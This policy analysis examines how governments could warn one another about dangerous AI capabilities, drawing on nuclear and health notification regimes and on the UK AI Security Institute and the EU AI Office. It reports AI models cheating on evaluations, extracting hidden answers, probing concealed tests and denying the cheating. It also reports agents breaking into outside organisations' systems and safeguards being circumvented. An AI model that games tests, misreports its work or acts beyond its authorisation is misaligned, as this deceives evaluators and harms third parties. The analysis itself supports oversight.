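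Under Article 4, the IAEA must inform all parties and member states of the notification, as well as any other country that may be affected. It gives the more detailed information to those that request it. WHO has more discretion over what it passes on. A state that sends an AI notification through a body like the IAEA should expect everybody to learn of it. That makes the route fast, but it may discourage a government from sending an uncertain warning.

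The Convention has no rules on clearance, so national law could require the regulator to wait for a minister's approval even where the regulator is both the warning point and the competent authority.

### Who does the work in different countries

The table compares arrangements that HERCA lists for five European countries. Most entries date from April or May 2024, but the Cyprus entry is from 2019.

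| Country | Warning point | Competent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Federal Situation Centre in the interior ministry | Radiation protection division of the climate ministry |
| Ireland | National police | Environmental Protection Agency |
| Cyprus | Civil defence operations centre | Radiation inspection service, under the labour ministry |
| Bulgaria | Nuclear Regulatory Agency | Nuclear Regulatory Agency |
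| Lithuania | State Nuclear Power Safety Inspectorate | State Nuclear Power Safety Inspectorate |

Austria, Ireland and Cyprus have no nuclear power plants and are much more likely to receive a warning than to send one. Their warning points are offices that were already staffed overnight. In Ireland, a police officer who receives a message from the International Atomic Energy Agency only has to pass it to the Environmental Protection Agency, which judges the radiation risk. Using existing offices costs little, but it adds a handover, and the officer has to recognise an unfamiliar message as urgent.

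Bulgaria has two working power reactors, and Lithuania is dismantling its plant at Ignalina. Both countries make a specialist regulator the warning point and the competent authority, so neither needs a handover between agencies. Five countries are too few to establish a rule, but the reasoning is sound. A country with major AI developers will send more warnings, so it should keep more technical knowledge close to the office that sends them. Countries without such developers could probably copy Austria or Ireland.

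Even if a single agency notifies foreign states, it may depend on another for reports. Lithuanian nuclear operators report to the State Nuclear Power Safety Inspectorate, but hospitals and companies that use radioactive sources report to the Radiation Protection Centre. If an accident with one of those sources could affect Latvia, the Centre would have to tell the Inspectorate before Lithuania could notify anyone through its usual channel. An AI law that required developers to send cyber reports to one body and biological-risk reports to another would create the same gap unless both bodies had to forward the reports to the notifying agency.

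The United States separates technical reporting from diplomacy. A nuclear power plant that declares an emergency must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour, and must also warn state and local authorities. Under the federal government's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex* of 2008, the State Department coordinated notifications to foreign governments. A technical agency could contact its foreign counterpart directly if a bilateral agreement allowed it, but had to keep the State Department informed. A similar arrangement for AI would let engineers exchange details quickly without leaving the recipient unsure who spoke for the government.

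### Calling the offices before an emergency

The 2001 meeting discussed several kinds of test. In the simplest, the IAEA sends a message to a warning point, whose staff should reply immediately. Another checks whether the warning point can reach its competent authority, and participants wanted the reply to include the time of contact. Governments should copy this second test, because a prompt reply from a night-duty officer doesn't show that the officer can reach the specialists.

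In 2001, the delegates expressed concern about how some contact points had performed in communication tests and found several errors in the distributed list. They noted that contact details changed often and recommended that the IAEA check them itself rather than wait for states to report changes.

An international exercise, JINEX-1, involved 55 states and 86 contact points. The IAEA sent about 20 messages during the exercise, some of them late, and most users found its website acceptable but slow. These figures don't show how many offices replied in time or sent the right notification. They also date from when the IAEA still sent weather forecasts by fax. USIE has since replaced the website, and officials can now practise on a copy of USIE.

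The delegates suggested using the website for routine messages as well as emergencies. This is good advice for AI too, because staff who use a channel every month are more likely to remember their passwords and will discover a wrong telephone number before an emergency. But routine messages should be clearly separate from urgent ones, as the delegates also recommended.

Competent authorities now meet every two years to review the system. The eleventh meeting took place in June 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told delegates that his agency was using the same framework to keep other countries informed about Ukraine's nuclear facilities, according to the IAEA's *Experts Assess Implementation of International Conventions on Nuclear Emergency Response*. Regular meetings cost far less than a large exercise, and they let the people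 who would exchange warnings get to know one another. States could start holding similar meetings about AI without a treaty.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope produced in nuclear reactors. No government had warned of a release. The IAEA asked countries in the region for information, and none reported an event that could explain the measurements.

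Scientists had to infer the source from the air samples. The stations were detecting almost nothing but ruthenium, whereas an accident at a working reactor would have released many radioactive substances. In November, France's radiation-safety institute, IRSN, used the measurements and weather data to place the probable source between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then confirmed unusually high levels in the southern Urals, where the Mayak nuclear complex reprocesses spent fuel. Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, denied that Mayak was the source. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) also placed the release in the southern Urals. The chemistry suggested an accident during the reprocessing of nuclear fuel.

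It is unclear whether this breached the Convention. A state has to notify only if a release could affect radiological safety in another country, and it makes that judgement itself. The levels measured in the rest of Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government that knew of the accident could have argued that it owed nobody a warning. However, when officials first learn of a release, they may not know how much has escaped or where the wind will take it, so as a precaution they should favour sending a warning.

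The IAEA had no power to settle the matter. The Convention does not give it a right, like WHO's, to seek verification when a suspected source state stays silent. Article 11 allows a dispute to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states can opt out of both, and the process would be far too slow to help in an emergency.

### Without a detector

European countries still learned about the ruthenium within days. Their instruments showed that something had happened and that people at home were safe, though the countries could not use the readings to force an explanation. Even countries without nuclear power can do this kind of monitoring. Austria's climate ministry runs a radiation early-warning system that includes measurements from neighbouring countries. Article 8 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires the IAEA to study, on request,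 whether a monitoring system is feasible for a party that has no nuclear activities and borders a nuclear state outside the treaty.

Foreign governments can detect a large radioactive release by sampling the air, but they cannot learn what an unreleased AI model can do that way. The model may sit on a company's servers for months without leaving any trace abroad. Even an incident can be hard to detect from outside, as with the breach of Australia's health portal. A government that suppresses a warning about a model therefore runs much less risk of exposure than one that hides a large radioactive release.

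Foreign experts can test a model themselves once a company releases it, but by then attackers may be able to use it too, and little time is left to make repairs quietly. Access before release, such as Britain had to Mythos, is the closest substitute for a radiation detector.

Deciding whom to warn is also harder with AI. After a nuclear accident, forecasters can use the wind to predict which countries the release will reach. A model that can break into a common operating system endangers every country that uses that system, whatever the distance. The sender would have to choose recipients by the software they run, or warn everyone and accept a greater risk of leaks.

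Recipients will need some evidence they can check for themselves. For a cyber-capable model, the notifying state could send confidential details of one flaw the model found, so that foreign engineers can confirm it on their own machines. This would not prove everything the model can do, as the dispute over the FreeBSD bug showed. The notifying state could also let a few foreign experts run supervised tests, or name an outside institute that has already tested the model and can answer recipients' questions.

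## What an agency needs in order to judge a capability report

Before a government can give other countries evidence about a model, its assessor has to answer four questions to find out whether the developer's report is right. Most of them require somebody to test the model, whereas health officials can answer the four questions in Annex 2 of the IHR largely from what doctors have seen.

| Question | What the assessor needs |
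|---|---|
| Do the tests support the claim? | Evaluators who can rerun the tests and read the model's working, enough computing power, and the exact version in the report |
| Is the capability new? | Results from older models and freely available ones on the same tests |
| How much harm could it do abroad, and how soon? | Classified knowledge of attackers and their targets, the developer's release plans, and specialists on call |
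| Do the safeguards hold? | Access to the model with and without its safeguards, and people who are good at breaking them |

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

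Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
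| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

An official with no evaluators who saw only the first figure would conclude that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos, and would probably just file the report. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* makes the same comparison. Another official who saw only the last figure would think the model could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, and might start calling foreign governments.

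The 71-hour estimate is the least certain of the three. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so its interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Experienced evaluators could reach a usable verdict without a reliable number, though they relied partly on the company's own evidence.

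OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and written answers about risk. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions. It warned, however, that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government assessor should be free to give its findings to the official who decides on a warning without asking the developer first.

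Models other than Sol also cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore have to read through what a model did, which takes much longer than reading a score.

The agency also has to know which version of a model a report describes. Observers disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks or hardly better, and the research organisation Epoch AI found that this was partly because two versions shared the name Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, and the later one, which Anthropic gave to selected partners, was much stronger. A capability report should identify the exact version, and so should any warning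 based on it.

### Britain's institute as the benchmark

AISI is the best available example of a government assessor that can do this work. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Its interim director was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Lee and Hedlin put the American testing centre's annual budget at about a sixth of AISI's.

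A new agency may find AISI's recruitment harder to copy than its budget. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. AISI can offer them early access to the most advanced models and work that matters to the government. A new agency that offered neither would struggle to attract such people.

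AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the main test, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

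AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt, and Mythos was still improving at that limit. An assessor with a tenth of that computing budget would have seen weaker performance and might have told its government not to worry.

Results rose again the next month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. An assessor that stopped assessing the model after its first verdict would have missed these results.

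By December AISI had a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its designers did not plant a way in. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished.

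GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the UK cybersecurity test cost $168, so a dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000. But the test had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. An agency therefore needs a permanent team that is already working on the next test when a developer's report arrives.

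Even a good assessor makes mistakes. A misconfigured router let the Astra models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test starting points both inside and outside the network. Anyone using the result in a warning would have to mention the error, because breaking into a network is a large part of a real attack.

AISI's main weakness is that, without regulatory power, it depends on companies and on Washington for access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. AISI evidently still had access to some OpenAI models, since it published the Astra results in December. But it cannot promise its own government a quick answer if it has to wait for another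 government's permission.

A legal right of access would help an agency judge a capability report. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that after an incident, an American agency should have extensive "black-box" access, so that it can give the model inputs and study its outputs. The agency would also get some "white-box" access to the model's internal workings, along with the developer's documents and test results. The proposal covers incidents after public release, so a law on capability reports would have to grant the same access earlier.

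Ortega would also require developers to write a "national security case" before release, a structured argument that supports each claim about the model's safety with evidence. This would save the assessor time. If new tests showed that a model could find serious software flaws on its own, the assessor could immediately see which of the developer's earlier claims no longer held.

An agency needs both access to companies' models and the technical expertise to judge them. Lee and Hedlin write that in China, many of the most experienced technical people work at private research institutes that cannot demand this access, while some government bodies lack technical capacity. A government in that position could give the experts the legal power to demand access or let an agency that has this power hire them.

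### New, harmful and protected

To find out whether a capability is new, the assessor has to run the same test on other models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, which is good evidence that the Astra models could do something their predecessor could not. The assessor should also test the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. If one of those has the same capability, attackers may already be using it, and foreign governments need advice on defence more than news of another company's unreleased model.

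The answer also goes out of date quickly. Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. By May, AISI had seen GPT-5.5 match Mythos's original 3 successes in 10 attempts. A warning in June that described this capability as unique to Mythos would have been wrong.

To judge the possible harm abroad, an assessor has to know who runs the vulnerable software as well as what the model can do. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank analysis, gives the example of Log4j, widely used software in which a flaw put millions of systems at risk overnight in 2021. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language. The assessor also has to know whether hostile groups are likely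 to get hold of the model or find the flaw themselves. Much of the information about these groups is secret, so some of the assessor's staff need security clearances and a working relationship with the intelligence services.

Zero Energy shows why the evaluators need this help. The simulated network had no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The NCSC called the result a significant step up but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI knew what the models had done, and the NCSC could explain what this meant for real networks. The assessor would need different specialists for a report about biological weapons.

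Evaluators need to test a model with its safeguards off to learn what it could do for someone who stole it or got round them, and again with the safeguards on to learn how difficult they are to get round. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) specifies that the safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. An official who missed that line could wrongly tell another government that any subscriber could use the models to break into a hardened network.

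Safeguards are often weaker than they look. The Star reported in May that AISI's testers took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips, and that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. An assessor should therefore also test a developer's claim that safeguards will contain a danger.

Testing with the safeguards off is risky. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise that it ran 122 times with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An agency without staff on call could cause the kind of incident it was set up to assess. It should keep such tests off the internet, as AISI did for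 Zero Energy.

### How many warnings would be right

Suppose an agency receives 40 capability reports a year, 2 of which describe dangers that other governments should know about. Suppose also that the assessor is right 90% of the time, both about reports that deserve a warning and about those that don't. These numbers are invented.

On average, the assessor will recognise 1.8 of the 2 real dangers. It will also raise false alarms on 10% of the other 38 reports, or 3.8. The government therefore sends 5.6 warnings a year, and only 32% of them are justified. The table shows the same calculation for an assessor that is right 70% of the time, and for an agency that forwards everything.

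| | Warnings a year | Justified | False alarms | Real dangers missed | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 5.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 32% |
| Right 70% of the time | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Forwards every report | 40 | 2 | 38 | 0 | 5% |

Even the good assessor's warnings are mostly false alarms, because real dangers are so rare among the reports. It sends about two false alarms for every justified warning, which is acceptable if a justified warning spares recipients more than twice the harm a false alarm causes them. The weaker assessor sends about eight false alarms for every justified warning, so a justified warning has to prevent more than eight times the harm of a false alarm. Recipients may start ignoring warnings long before the ratio gets that high.

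If a second assessor, also right 90% of the time, checked the 5.6 warnings before they went out, about 2 would remain and 81% of those would be justified. But the two assessors together would miss almost 0.4 real dangers a year instead of 0.2. The improvement depends on the two making different mistakes, and agencies that both relied on the developer's test results would tend to be wrong about the same reports.

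In practice nobody would know whether an assessor was right 90% of the time, because it would see only 10 real dangers in five years. An assessor that catches 90% of dangers would miss 1 of them on average and one that catches 70% would miss 3, but luck could easily hide that difference. The government would learn more by regularly mixing invented reports with known answers into the genuine ones it sends the assessor, much as WHO tests focal points with invented emergencies.

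### Passing reports on unjudged

A government could avoid the cost of an assessor by forwarding every developer report to other states with a label such as "low confidence" or "high confidence". This would be fast, and no official could suppress a report by judging it unimportant. A country with its own evaluators might also reach a better verdict than the sender.

Evaluators abroad can do little without the model. They would have the developer's description and perhaps some test scores, and Sol's scores show how misleading test scores can be. In the invented example, recipients would have to look through 40 reports to find the 2 that mattered. Leaks would also become more likely, and developers might respond by writing vaguer reports.

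The label does not solve this, because somebody has to choose it. An official who has not tested the model has no basis for choosing "high" or "low", and a developer has commercial reasons to understate a danger or exaggerate what its product can do. AISI's description of its Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling" is useful to a foreign government, but AISI could write it only because it had tested the models and knew the limits of its tests.

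A label on an untested report should therefore describe the evidence. It could give the exact model version, who tested it, whether the safeguards were on, and whether anyone outside the company has checked the result. An official with no knowledge of AI could fill this in within an hour, and the recipient would not mistake it for a judgment on the report.

There is a good case for forwarding a report before anyone has assessed it when waiting is clearly more dangerous than a false alarm. If a developer reports that someone has stolen the weights of a model that can break into common operating systems, other governments should hear about it the same day. The notifying agency should tell them that nobody has yet assessed the claim and when to expect the assessor's findings. Most other reports can wait for those findings, as long as the assessor has a deadline.

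## The EU AI Office as recipient and judge

The EU's AI Office receives developers' reports and can also test the models they describe. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

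The information the Office receives could matter far outside Europe. American companies that sell models in the EU must give the Office information that they don't have to give the US government, so the EU may sometimes know more about an American model than any other government does.

### What companies have to send

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. From it, the Office learns that a large model is coming, but very little about what the model can do.

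Most of the detail comes through the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that companies that refuse must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how they do so.

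| Document | Deadline | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria | 2 weeks after it meets them, or after the developer learns that it will | Article 52 |
| Safety and Security Framework, the company's general method for measuring and limiting risks | 5 business days after the company adopts or updates it | Code |
| Model Report, on one model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks | By release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith | Code |
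| Incident report: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Code |
| Incident report: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Code |
| Incident report: a death | 10 days | Code |
| Incident report: serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Code |

The Model Report is the nearest thing in EU law to a capability report, but it can arrive too late to be a useful warning. Suppose testers discover on 1 June that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, and the company releases the model in Europe on 1 July. The full report could reach the Office around 22 July, more than seven weeks after the discovery. If criminals used the model to break into a hospital's network on 5 July and the company found out that day, the incident report would be due on 10 July, before the Model Report.

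The Code also allows a company to redact the Model Report where national-security law requires it. An American order could therefore remove the details a European assessor most needs.

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, but it sets no number of days. The Code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

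The Commission has published a template for these reports, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. The first report should give, as far as the company knows:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the evidence that the model was involved;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

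The company can send its analysis of the root cause later, along with any related patterns, such as near misses. This is a sensible way to get an early report from a company that is still investigating, and it resembles the two-stage message in nuclear law. But the template doesn't cover which countries outside the EU are exposed or whether the company has already told another government, and an official would have to find out both before using the report in a warning.

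The five-day limit for reporting stolen weights is much too long, because thieves could copy the model many times before the Office heard about the theft. Even the two-day limit for critical infrastructure is twice the time a country gets to notify WHO after assessing an outbreak.

Two gaps in the EU AI Act could keep reports from reaching the AI Office. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore does not cover incidents during testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

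The lawyers' argument is serious, but it should not succeed in every case. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has clearly left the laboratory, even if nobody intended it to. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model already on sale. But it probably does apply to a capability that testers find inside the laboratory, and the EU would then have no right to a report when a warning would help most.

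### What the Office may pass on

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. Under Recital 167, they should protect trade secrets as well as public and national security. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the Act for failing to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator, which carries much less risk. A confidential warning to a foreign government falls between the two, because the information leaves the reach of EU law without becoming public.

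Inside the EU, the Office can share reports with national authorities, which have the same duty of confidentiality. But the formal procedures are slow. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 gives the Office up to 30 days to supply that information. Member states and the Commission also meet in the AI Board, which reviewed AI capabilities and incidents on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). In an emergency, the Office would have to contact national cyber agencies directly.

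Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU, where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement with those countries guarantees adequate protection. The Office has no duty to use this power to warn anyone. It can share confidential information only with countries that have already signed an arrangement, and a government that tries to negotiate one during an emergency will lose days.

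The words "regulatory authorities" may also exclude Britain's AISI, which is probably better able to use a technical report than any other foreign body but has no regulatory powers. The Commission might have to send the material to a British regulator and hope it reached AISI quickly.

Article 78(4) adds that the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. A lawyer could use this to defend an urgent warning, but it only preserves powers granted elsewhere. Without an arrangement, the safest course would be to leave everything confidential out of the warning. A message telling foreign governments to patch a certain product by Friday would contain no trade secrets and might still prevent most of the harm.

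### Staff, scientists and access to models

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that more than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the unit at 36 people in late July.

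AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office would hire another 38 people to monitor AI companies. They will also work on deepfakes and explicit images, so probably only some of them will test dangerous models.

The Commission can also pay outsiders to test models, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That would pay for useful tests, but not for a permanent team like AISI's, which has more than 100 technical staff.

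The Office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it advertised jobs at between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, which is decent pay for an academic but far below what AI companies offer. The Office still attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI. It took much longer to find a lead scientific adviser, who supports model testing, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it has now appointed one.

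Critics consider the Office far too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A researcher quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimated that about 35 people supervised the most powerful models and that the job needed more than 150.

These targets cover all supervision, including routine compliance. Judging a few urgent reports a year would take fewer people, as long as the Office protected their time, which could be hard. In the same article, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because they make headlines. She is right about enforcement as a whole, and her warning is also a reason to give urgent reports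 their own small team.

Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* describes the role of a scientific panel of 60 experts that the Office can also call on. The panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the systemic-risk criteria. An alert must give reasons and describe the facts. After informing the AI Board, the Commission can use its powers to demand information or evaluate the model.

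This lets independent scientists raise a danger that officials have overlooked or would rather ignore. But an alert to the Office does not oblige it to act or to warn another country. The Commission also appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, and in late November they were still scoping their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk and weapons, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

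Companies used to decide whether to give the AI Office access to their models. KFGO reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access in the spring, while talks with Anthropic had not got that far. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission. Since August, Article 92 has allowed the Office to demand access to models, including their source code, and to appoint outside experts to evaluate them. It must consult the AI Board first.

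A legal right is much better than goodwill, but Washington could still obstruct the AI Office, as it has AISI. If the White House ordered a company to keep a new model from the AI Office, the company would probably accept a European fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover rather than break American law.

### The first months of enforcement

The Office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, while other requests concerned copyright and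 training data.

The Office faced a harder test over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to Foo (2026). In October, however, Constantin relayed a Euronews report that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient.

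On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). The scientific panel helped write the questions. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

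Three days later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had sent incident reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

A deadline that runs from the company's awareness never starts if the company notices nothing, which is a serious weakness in any system of incident reports. OpenAI took about two months to discover the breach of Australia's health portal. The Office could reduce the problem by requiring companies to search their records for similar cases after each incident.

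The Commission says it wants a "constructive dialogue" with companies, and Virkkunen described information requests as the normal first step before an investigation. Campaigners wanted the Commission to use its powers early and more forcefully. In November, three civil-society groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, argued in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

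The Commission's patience is defensible in ordinary enforcement. It had held its powers for only three months, and a badly prepared case against a large company could fail in court. But warnings need to go out sooner. Roughly four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Office was still asking how many incidents there had been, and by then foreign governments would have had little use for a warning.

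### How well could the Office judge a report?

The Office has the legal power to check whether tests support a developer's claim, and it has some capable staff. But it has not yet shown publicly that it can test a new model in days, as AISI did with Mythos.

The Office is better placed to tell whether a capability is new, because it receives Frameworks and Model Reports from most of the leading developers and can compare their results, including some the companies never publish. But each company reports on its own tests, so the Office would have to run the same tests on several models to use this advantage.

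The AI Office is probably weakest at judging harm abroad, because the EU has no spy agency of its own and relies on what national services choose to share about attackers. ENISA can help with software flaws but not with a hostile state's plans.

The Office can demand access to a model and test its safeguards itself. The Code tells companies to give evaluators versions of the model with minimal safeguards where security allows, and recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. If the Office regularly received the evaluators' findings, it would have evidence from outside the company before the model was released.

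The Office is therefore a good place to send reports, but it is not yet a dependable judge of urgent ones. A right to receive capability reports before release, arrangements with national intelligence services, and a small team on call at night would help more than hiring another hundred people.

### Who would notify for the Union

The AI Act does not specify who should warn other governments on the EU's behalf. The EU handles such warnings differently in health than in nuclear safety.

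In health, each EU member state has its own focal point and notifies WHO itself. EU law requires the national authority to alert the EU's early-warning system no later than it notifies WHO.

Euratom is a party to the Early Notification Convention alongside the member states. If Bulgaria's Kozloduy nuclear plant had an accident, Bulgaria would still notify the IAEA itself. Under a separate EU arrangement, Bulgaria would also inform the Commission, which would pass the information to the other member states. Euratom's membership lets the Commission exchange messages under the Convention in its own name, within the limits of Euratom's powers.

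In both patterns, a member state is the first to know, as when a Bulgarian plant reports to its national regulator or a Spanish doctor reports to Spanish officials. AI developers instead report to the AI Office in Brussels, and national governments may know nothing until the Office tells them. This is the best argument for letting the Commission send the notification.

It is also unclear which member state should act for a model built in California and used everywhere in Europe. France would be the natural sender for a model from Mistral, a French company. For an American model, 27 governments could each wait for another to act, or send 27 slightly different warnings. The EU treaties already allow the Commission to represent the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy. The Union also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in its own name in 2024, so it could join a treaty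 on AI warnings as Euratom joined the nuclear one.

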